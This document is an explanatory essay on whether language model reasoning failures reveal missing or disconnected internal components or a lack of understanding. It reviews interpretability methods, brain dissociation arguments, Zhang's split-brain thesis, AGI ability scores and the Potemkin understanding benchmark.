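# Do Language Model Failures Show Missing or Disconnected Parts, or a Lack of Understanding?

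## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often fail at one task while succeeding at another that seems to need the same knowledge. Researchers disagree about what such a failure reveals. In an invented example, a model correctly answers that the capital of Hungary is Budapest and that the Danube runs through Budapest. But when the user asks which river runs through the capital of Hungary, the model wrongly answers the Tisza, another Hungarian river.

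Perhaps the model lacks a step. It can find a capital and a river, but nothing in it uses the result of one search as the subject of the next. Or perhaps it has every step, and did reach "Budapest" while processing the long question, but the result never got to where it was needed. Other researchers would take the wrong answer as a sign that the model never understood how countries, capitals and rivers relate, and that its two right answers were just common phrases. Still others would blame the question, because the user may have demanded a one-word reply, and the same model may get it right if allowed to write a sentence of working first.

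We cannot decide between these accounts from three answers. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish failures that stem from the models' design and appear across many tasks, limitations in a single domain, and unstable successes, which a small change of wording overturns. The Hungarian mistake could be any of these. To find out which, someone would have to ask about many countries in many wordings. Even then, they would still have to interpret the resulting pattern, in which one ability fails while another survives (psychologists call this a dissociation).

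A *component* is a part of a model that does an identifiable job. A *missing component* is a computation that the task needs and the model performs nowhere. In the Hungarian example, the short questions show that the model can do both searches, so the missing component would have to be the operation that feeds the result of one into the other. A *disconnected component* is a computation the model does perform, or information it does hold, that fails to reach the step that needs it. In that case, something equivalent to "Budapest" would be present in the model's internal numbers while it processes the long question, but the part that finds a city's river would never receive it. Both cases end in the answer "Tisza", so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between question and answer.

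### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost every chatbot runs on a transformer, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a very large arithmetic function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights step by step until the network does well at some goal. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding that such a system can only predict text, because the goal a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what it does.

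A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of *layers* then revises these lists one layer at a time. The list at one token position after one layer is an *internal state*.

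Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. *Attention* moves information between positions through several *heads* working in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from every state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The *feed-forward block*, or *MLP* (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models, describes a rough division of labor in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

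Both kinds add their results to the state without replacing it:

state after a layer = state before it + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution

So the state at any depth is the token's original list plus everything the layers have added so far, and a later layer can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, a final step converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again to get the next one.

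Within a single pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and only from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose, in the invented example, that the model has forty layers, that it arrives at "Budapest" in layer 30, and that the MLP that turns cities into rivers is in layer 20. That MLP cannot use the result, because it comes from a later layer. Moving to a later position does not help, because later positions can read a layer-30 state only from layer 31 upward. The model therefore cannot combine the two facts, even though it has both. But if it first writes "The capital of Hungary is Budapest", the word becomes part of the text, and the next pass takes it in at the first layer, early enough for layer 20 to use. Developers train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps like this before they reply, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language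 Models*, report that this improves performance on logic and relational reasoning tasks. Researchers have measured two-fact failures in real models, but a result that arrives in too late a layer is only one possible explanation.

### Reading internal states and altering them

Anyone can inspect all the numbers inside an openly available model, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking. Researchers have some methods for interpreting them and others for changing them to see what happens.

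A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states. To look for "Budapest" in the Hungarian example, the researcher would collect states from many questions of the same form, label each with the correct capital, and train the probe to predict the label from the state. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the states contain enough information to recover the capital. This does not show that the model uses the information, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. A state may carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models so that a certain grammatical property could not help them with their task, and probes still recovered the property reliably.

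A powerful probe can also mislead by learning the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. In the Hungarian case, it might detect "Hungary" in the model's state and learn from its own training labels that Hungary goes with Budapest. The probe, not the model, would then be linking the country to its capital. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which involves training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

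The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step to a state from the middle of the stack and lists the tokens closest to that state. It needs no extra training. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate its use and its limits with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at the word "Tower". When they copied that state into the model's run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", an effect that the top of the list would not have predicted.

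Their copying step is an instance of *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. It takes three passes: one to save the values, one to record the normal answer to the other prompt, and one to make the substitution. For the Hungarian question, a researcher might save a state from "Which river runs through Budapest?" and insert it while the model processes "the capital of Hungary". If the answer becomes "the Danube", the later layers can use the inserted information, as one would expect if a component were disconnected. But a state saved from too late a layer may already contain "Danube", in which case the patch would supply the answer itself. If the output does not change, the researcher may have patched the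 wrong place.

*Ablation* means switching off part of a model to see which abilities suffer. The crudest way is to set the part's output to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that internal values are seldom zero in normal operation, so performance may drop because the rest of the network receives an abnormal input. Substituting the part's average value does less harm, and substituting its value from another example avoids the problem. Even then, an ablation shows only that the part matters. Disabling a head that only detects that the text is a question might ruin the answer about the river, even though the head holds no information about rivers. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the part is unused either, since models often have several routes to one answer and another route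 may take over.

Reading a model's internal states and altering them work best together. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states and found that the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. That is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe alone.

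A more ambitious goal is to find a *circuit*, a small subgraph of the model (a set of components and the connections between them) that is enough to reproduce the model's behavior on one task. Hanna and colleagues say a circuit usually makes up no more than 5% of the model. To test a candidate, they run the model on an input such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", but replace the values outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is sufficient for the task.

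The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came just before it, so the position of C is marked as following B. At the second B, a head in the next layer locates the position marked this way and copies C forward. Disconnection here would mean that the second head is undamaged but cannot locate C because it does not receive the first head's marks.

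Circuits are harder to identify cleanly in larger models. Ideally a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for its task, but Barez and colleagues point out that strict necessity and strict sufficiency are both hard to achieve, because behavior often depends on redundant pathways and on components outside the circuit that handle unusual cases. A circuit is also defined only for the set of questions that the researcher used to find it. A circuit that explains how a model answers "Which river runs through Budapest?" may play no part in answering the longer question.

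### What "understanding" means in the dispute

Better instruments will not settle the whole question, because people in the debate do not always mean the same thing by "understand". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differing assumptions about what understanding requires, and less to disputes over the evidence.

One meaning of "understanding" is, roughly, the ability to use information appropriately from one task to another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding and distinguishes it from people's embodied, experiential understanding. In this sense, erratic failure is direct evidence against a model's understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer argued in 2023 that AI systems' unpredictable errors and poor generalization are key signs that they do not understand. Queloz and Beckmann (2026),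 in *Why We Care About Understanding*, find this inference reasonable but do not equate understanding with competence. For them, competence lies in what someone succeeds in doing, and understanding lies in how that person's mind is organized. They say people look for understanding because they usually see too little of what someone does to judge their competence directly.

That points to another meaning of understanding, a grasp of how facts are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from this meaning in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they describe understanding as seeing the connections that bind a subject together. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues use two imaginary systems to show how much this kind of understanding can differ from test performance. Both systems predict how far an object falls in a given time.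 LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignores air resistance and gets 76%. A researcher who equates understanding with performance must rank LOOK-UP higher, but one who cares about internal structure will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. The second researcher will treat the scores as indirect evidence at best.

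A common test for this kind of grasp is to ask what would follow if some fact were different. For example, if Hungary moved its capital to Szeged, which lies on the Tisza, which river would run through the capital? A system can work out the answer if it connects the facts, but not if it has only stored the phrase "Budapest, on the Danube".

The remaining meaning of "understanding" is contact with what words refer to. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *grounding*. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces the problem to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols can mean anything to a system that handles them only by their form, unless someone outside supplies the meaning. A language model trained only on text, for example, has processed descriptions of the Danube but has had no contact with the river. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects the main replies. Piantadosi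 and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, as it must for "prime number" or "justice", and that text contains many such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from. Pavlick prefers to study models' internal states to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

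The meaning of "understanding" determines what the Hungarian mistake shows. If understanding means use across tasks, the mistake is itself a shortfall in understanding. If it means a grasp of connections, the mistake is evidence of a shortfall, and the strength of that evidence depends on what happened inside the model. If it requires contact with the river, the mistake is irrelevant, because a model that answered "the Danube" every time would still lack that contact.

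### Why the diagnosis matters

A developer who thinks a component is missing will train the model further or build the component in. That effort is wasted if the component exists and is only disconnected from the rest of the model. Letting the model write "Budapest" before it answers may then be enough. If the model never grasped the relation, practice on capitals and rivers might improve its answers about capitals and rivers but little else. If the question was a bad test, the developer needs to fix the test.

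The same choice comes up in the design of whole models. Mahowald and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models might reason better if their command of grammar and their ability to use language in the world relied on separate mechanisms, as they appear to in the human brain. Hanna and colleagues point out that if current models lack this separation, new designs or training methods may be needed to produce it, but if models already have it and still reason badly, separation is not enough for good reasoning.

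Keller and Eisenmann recount a case that shows how much the repair can depend on the diagnosis. In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, variations on a classic psychological test. In the original, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still said the person would expect chocolate. He concluded that it probably could not track what others believe. Pi and colleagues later traced many errors of this kind to a narrower failure to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt removed many of the errors, though that does not show that the models track beliefs as people do.

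How we explain a model's failures also affects how far we should trust its scores. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but the doctor doesn't know whether it relied on shortcuts that will fail on this patient. Because the case is unusual, it is also hard to tell which past cases resemble it. The doctor therefore needs to know what in the model stays the same from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann add that low scores can also mislead, because competing signals inside a model may keep the result of a sound procedure from reaching the output. A model that answers "Tisza" might have worked out "Danube" before a stronger association between Hungary and the Tisza overrode it.

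## The view that parts are missing or disconnected

Researchers who think models have missing or disconnected parts often start from the human brain, where an injury can destroy one ability and leave another intact. The best-known argument of this kind is in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2024).

Mahowald and colleagues propose testing language and thought separately in language models, because treating them as a single ability leads to two mistakes. The first is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and the second is to assume that a model that thinks badly must be a bad model of language.

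*Formal competence* is command of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also know odd exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which is fine even though "a days" is wrong.

*Functional competence* is the use of language in the world, and it has four main domains. Formal reasoning covers logic, mathematics and unfamiliar problems. World knowledge covers facts and common sense. Situation tracking means keeping up with people, objects and events as a story or conversation unfolds. Social reasoning means working out what other people believe and intend. In these terms, the invented model that put the Tisza in Hungary's capital made a functional mistake, although its English was perfect.

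### Language and thought in the brain

Part of the evidence for this division comes from brain scans of healthy people. Researchers use functional MRI, which tracks activity across the brain, to check whether the same areas respond when a volunteer does a language task and another task, such as mathematics. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, make sense of computer programs or think about what someone else believes.

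The rest of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or a degenerative disease. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can neither produce nor understand more than a small set of words. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. If this reasoning depended on the brain's language network, they should have lost it too.

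Other brain networks seem to do that work. Logic and mathematics engage the "multiple demand network", even when the problem is stated in words, and patients with more damage in this network do worse on tests of reasoning. The "default network" tracks whole stories, whereas the language network does not seem to track anything longer than a clause. Another network responds when people infer what someone else is thinking.

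Two groups of patients show opposite patterns of impairment in language and world knowledge, which is called a *double dissociation*. People with aphasia may struggle to find words but can often still reason about objects and events presented without language. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but lose facts such as the usual color of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

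Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object to this use of evidence from patients. They take a separation seen in damaged brains as evidence that the supposedly separate parts work together in healthy ones. They add that language and thought may use different mechanisms in adults even if the two did not develop separately. For example, learning a word may reshape the concept behind it, and grammar may limit which thoughts a person can express. Tests of general reasoning in people with aphasia would miss such effects.

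The brain scans resolve part of this objection, because the people scanned were healthy. If language and arithmetic shared their machinery in normal use, arithmetic should activate the language network, and it does not. But scans of adults cannot show how the abilities developed, and Mahowald and colleagues accept much of their critics' case on that point. They note that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. The evidence therefore supports separate machinery in adults but leaves open how much one ability needed the other to develop. The question about development may matter more for language models, which learn mainly from text.

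A similar dispute concerns action. Neurologists have long distinguished aphasia from apraxia, which is difficulty planning movements. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* accepts that distinction but argues that people's use of language depends on the body to varying degrees.

### From the brain to the model

To apply the distinction to models, Mahowald and colleagues first have to show that models are good at formal tasks and much less reliable at functional ones. One formal test uses pairs of sentences such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", and a model passes if it prefers the grammatical one. A small model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears got 86% of a large set of these pairs right, compared with 89% for people. Models also show some grasp of rare constructions like "Surprising though I know it may be", which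 occurred only 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences.

The functional results were much less consistent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could do arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones. Models also produced passages such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." One example separates the two competences within a single sentence. Models can recognize the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax is better, they may fail to conclude that the semantics is better too.

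Mahowald and colleagues also point to similarities between models and the brain's language network. Researchers can use a model's internal states to predict how the network will respond to new sentences. Mahowald and colleagues tell critics who fault models for bad arithmetic to "give language models a break", because the language network cannot do mathematics or follow a plot, and we should not be surprised if a system that resembles it can't either.

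They infer from this that a model that uses language as people do may need separate mechanisms for language and for other kinds of thought. Developers could build in this separation by joining a language model to other modules, such as a calculator or a separate memory. Mahowald and colleagues call this *architectural modularity*. Specialized parts could instead form during training, which they call *emergent modularity*. Developers can encourage this with designs such as "mixture of experts", in which different subnetworks carry out different computations.

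The first version of the argument, a preprint from January 2023, was bolder. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) wrote that models "fail" at functional tasks and that their functional competence "remains in its infancy". They concluded that human-like general intelligence "cannot be reached simply by getting really good at predicting upcoming words". They also thought that models could not, by design, follow long texts, since most could then take in only 512 to 2,048 tokens.

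By 2024 they described functional performance as "spotty" but denied that functional competence was out of reach for models trained on language. They wrote only that mastering both competences "could" require separate mechanisms, and called this a speculation. They also granted that a system without the brain's divisions could, in theory, behave the same way.

They were right to be cautious, because the step from brains to models is the weakest in the argument. The brain's organization shows that separate mechanisms are one way for a system to both talk and reason, but not that they are the only way. Poor reasoning scores can't distinguish between a model that lacks a mechanism for reasoning, one whose mechanism is disconnected, and one whose mechanism works badly. The scores also can't show whether training has already produced specialized parts, so Hanna and colleagues compared circuits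 inside models.

Some evidence suggests that models acquire the two competences at different times. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* followed one model through its training and used its internal states to predict people's brain activity. Between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, the model began to write well-formed prose, and its states began to predict activity in one hemisphere of the brain better than in the other. Its scores on school mathematics and common-sense questions did not change in step with this difference. This fits the distinction between formal and functional competence, although a single mechanism that learns easy things before hard ones could also produce the same pattern.

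Leivada and colleagues doubt that models have even formal competence. When they asked ChatGPT to judge sentences in which the verb disagreed with its subject, it caught some errors and missed others. It once defended a faulty sentence by saying that "was" agreed with "sounds". They argue that a person who has learned the rule spots violations consistently and would never give that explanation. But their evidence is a few exchanges with ChatGPT in 2023, and explaining grammar is a different task from using it.

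Models have done better than people on other tests of agreement. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lampinen, who noticed that earlier studies had given instructions to people but not to models. When Lampinen put just two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 70 billion weights outperformed people on almost all the nested sentences in the test.

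That result also weakens the comparison with the brain. People find agreement harder as more words come between subject and verb, because their memory is limited, while a transformer can access every earlier word. Lappin concludes that recent experiments support the broad distinction between formal and functional competence, but that people and models handle even formal tasks differently.

The boundary between formal and functional competence is also hard to draw for general world knowledge. The abstract of *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, a NeurIPS talk on the framework, calls the distinction there "much less clear-cut". Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and sentences as formal, and knowledge that a person could also get from a picture as functional, but a model that learns from text gets both from the same sentences.

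### Explaining a procedure but failing to carry it out

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, finds a different disconnection, between explaining a procedure and executing it. When Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it replied that 9.11 was larger and gave the difference as 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and compared the same two numbers correctly in its worked example.

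Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and says that models develop one pathway for describing procedures and another for executing them, with no automatic link between them. Zhang uses "comprehension" to mean only the ability to explain something well. Zhang attributes the syndrome to three constraints in how transformers are built and trained.

One constraint is in how a model represents symbols. Training has to find a single starting list for each token that works wherever the token appears. In simplified form:

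best list for a token = the list *e* that minimizes the total, over all contexts containing the token, of the average value of −log *p*(next token | *e*, rest of the context)

The penalty −log *p* is large when the model gave a low probability, *p*, to the token that actually came next. Zhang argues that the model's representation of "9.11" is a compromise because the string appears in dates and software versions as well as in mathematics. The model cannot reliably treat it purely as a number.

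Zhang tested this on LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023. The model completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Zhang also measured the distances between the word lists for different numbers. These distances should be small for neighboring numbers if the model represents their order, but "10" was closer to "1" (0.20) than to "9" (0.55).

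These findings show that number tokens carry other associations and don't lie in a neat order. They are weaker evidence that this causes mistakes in arithmetic. The word "greater" in a question could still lead later layers to use the numerical meaning. Zhang also attributes the irregular grouping of decimals to how the model splits text into tokens, which is a different problem from averaging over contexts. One anomaly Zhang reports is that "6" is closer to "10" than to "7", but the distances given, 0.59 to "10" and 0.40 to "7", show the opposite.

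Another constraint, Zhang argues, is that attention can only mix what is already there. For 43 × 78, it can bring together the two numbers and the multiplication sign, but the feed-forward blocks must produce 3354. The blocks that Zhang analyzes compute functions whose graphs are made of flat pieces, so they cannot multiply exactly, though a large enough block could come close within a limited range. Training rewards only the correct next token, and Zhang thinks this leads the blocks to memorize problems with their answers instead of learning a method.

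To check this, Zhang followed ten additions and ten multiplications through the layers of LLaMA2-7B. The similarity between each layer's state and the final state rose gradually from about 0.07 to about 0.48. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model assembles stored patterns, but a model that carried out a real method over many layers would also approach its answer gradually.

Zhang also cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth, in a single pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, but wrongly says that multiplication lies outside this class, which includes whole-number multiplication. The memorization claim has better support from other researchers' work. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many layers rather than a single general procedure.

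The remaining constraint, which gives the syndrome its name, is that nothing in training rewards the model for using an explanation of multiplication to do a sum. The explanation and the line "56 × 76 = 4256" are both just text to predict. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations, as an instruction, as an equation and as a sentence about an everyday situation. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the internal states for the instructions formed one cluster. The states for the equations and everyday sentences were far from that cluster and closer to each other.

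We would expect such a gap if explanation and execution used separate pathways, but it could also arise because instructions and sums are different kinds of text. Zhang would have to disable one supposed pathway and check whether the other still worked, or patch states from one into the other, to tell these two explanations apart. The neurological part of the thesis is an analogy, since surgeons create a split brain by cutting the fibers between its two halves, and nobody has found a comparable cut in these models.

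Zhang's thesis combines both kinds of fault. A component is missing if the feed-forward blocks never learned to multiply, and an explanation is disconnected if it is correct but cannot guide the calculation. Letting the model write out its steps can help in either case. Zhang accepts this but calls such methods "compensatory rather than curative", and predicts that the split will persist in larger models and in models trained to reason.

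Zhang left testing that prediction to future work and studied models without tools or written reasoning. The thesis therefore mostly concerns what a model can do in a single pass. Newer systems that can work through a problem in writing are far better at mathematics.

### The missing memory

Some researchers argue that models lack whole faculties. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The tests cover ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points.

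| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tests include recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation and an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to "amnesia" because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction.

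This is the most convincing case of a missing component, because it does not rest on test scores alone. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so nothing in one conversation changes the model that answers the next. The retrieval score looks more like evidence of a disconnected part. Both models could quickly produce ideas and facts from their training, but they got no points for avoiding invented answers. Some of the invented answers may concern facts that the model has learned but cannot reliably retrieve.

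Workarounds can hide the missing memory. A developer can put a whole history of documents and conversations into the prompt, or have a search program fetch the relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say that long prompts are inefficient and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, says that models use such methods to "fake persistence". Reynolds also objects to weighting the ten abilities equally, because a system can then earn points for speed even if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% overall but zero for memory, which would leave it badly impaired.

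The scores are limited evidence about missing parts. Hendrycks and colleagues let graders use their own judgment and acknowledge that many of the tests draw on several abilities at once, so a low score does not necessarily mean that one particular mechanism is missing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also lists zeros for every kind of memory storage, but it reanalyzes the same scores, so it is not independent confirmation.

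GPT-4 got no points for deduction or for reasoning about other people's beliefs, and GPT-5 got full marks for both. These are among the functional abilities that Mahowald and colleagues found weak, so at least some of those weaknesses were not permanent. The scores cannot show whether specialized mechanisms for these abilities formed in GPT-5, as the idea of emergent modularity would suggest.

Newer models have no comparable scores. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The next month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition of AGI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

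Giving a model lasting memory takes more than continuing to train it while people use it. Zhang cites a 2025 study in which Zucchet and colleagues found that new facts quickly corrupted older ones stored in the feed-forward layers, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a new method for retaining knowledge as a model keeps learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has cofounded a company to build continually learning agents, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that such forgetting is "totally curable". If Sutton is right, neural networks could have lasting memory, and today's models lack it because of how developers train and run them.

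## The view that the failures show a lack of understanding

A model that cannot remember yesterday's conversation lacks long-term memory, but it is harder to say what is missing when a model defines a concept correctly and then misuses it. Some researchers conclude that the model never had the concept, and that its definition misled us because we took it as a sign of understanding, as we would from a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Its title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

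In the opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it has to write in that scheme, it supplies words that don't rhyme. It seems to recognize this when asked about the result. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

### Why an exam for people may not work on a model

A teacher can usually tell whether a student knows what a haiku is by asking a few good questions. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

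They put this in mathematical form. Let *X* be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each string in *X* the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of all the interpretations that people might have, including the wrong ones. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* for which this holds:

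if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because any human misunderstanding of it would lead to at least one wrong answer.

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. The table shows which poems each group would accept.

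| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model | yes | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, a question chosen to reveal human misreadings, because both kinds of confused person wrongly accept it. The model correctly rejects it but then wrongly accepts a 4-7-5 poem. No person in the example gives both answers, so the keystone does not reveal the model's misreading.

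Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f*\*. Each string that it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Keystones are a valid test for models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals *F*ₕ, though it would be enough for every misreading found in models to occur in people too. If models have misreadings of their own, a model could get a perfect score on an exam written for people while having any of many wrong interpretations of the concept.

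This reasoning is sound but difficult to apply. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people misunderstand a concept, so nobody can prove that a given set of questions is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore assumed that questions asking for a definition form one, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is.

### Defining a concept and using it

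Their benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, which overall defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, they checked whether it could also use the concept in three kinds of task.

In the classification task, the model had to determine whether an example fitted the concept, for instance whether two words form a slant rhyme. The examples of biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three experts decided by majority vote which biases each post showed. In the generation task, the model had to produce an example under extra constraints, such as a passage about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to change an example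 so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by filling in the hidden part of a haiku.

The main result is a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. These figures are on different scales because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a doubled rate of 1 means chance performance.

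Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 55 wrong. Its error rate is 27.5%, and its potemkin rate is twice that, 0.55. Random guessing would get about 100 wrong and score 1.00, while a model that got all 200 wrong would score 2.00. The rate is doubled so that it can be read as the share of questions on which the model guessed. A model that guessed on 110 questions and got the other 90 right without guessing would get about 55 wrong. But this reading doesn't apply to a model that follows a wrong rule instead of guessing, and readers can easily mistake the potemkin rate for a failure rate. The news site PPC Land did so in *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*, where it reported that models misapplied concepts "more than half the time", although the true figure is a little over a quarter.

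The generation and editing rates do not need to be halved, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not double them. Some critics halved them too, which makes the models look better than they were. On a common scale, the models made fewer errors in classification than in the other tasks.

| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, % wrong | Generation, % wrong | Editing, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
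| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| **Overall** | **0.55** | **27.5** | **40** | **40** |

These error rates are high for models that had just defined the concepts correctly. But the critics' main objection is that people also misapply concepts they can define. A student can memorize the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) and fail to find one in an unfamiliar game. If that happens often, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and this kind of failure is not peculiar to machines.

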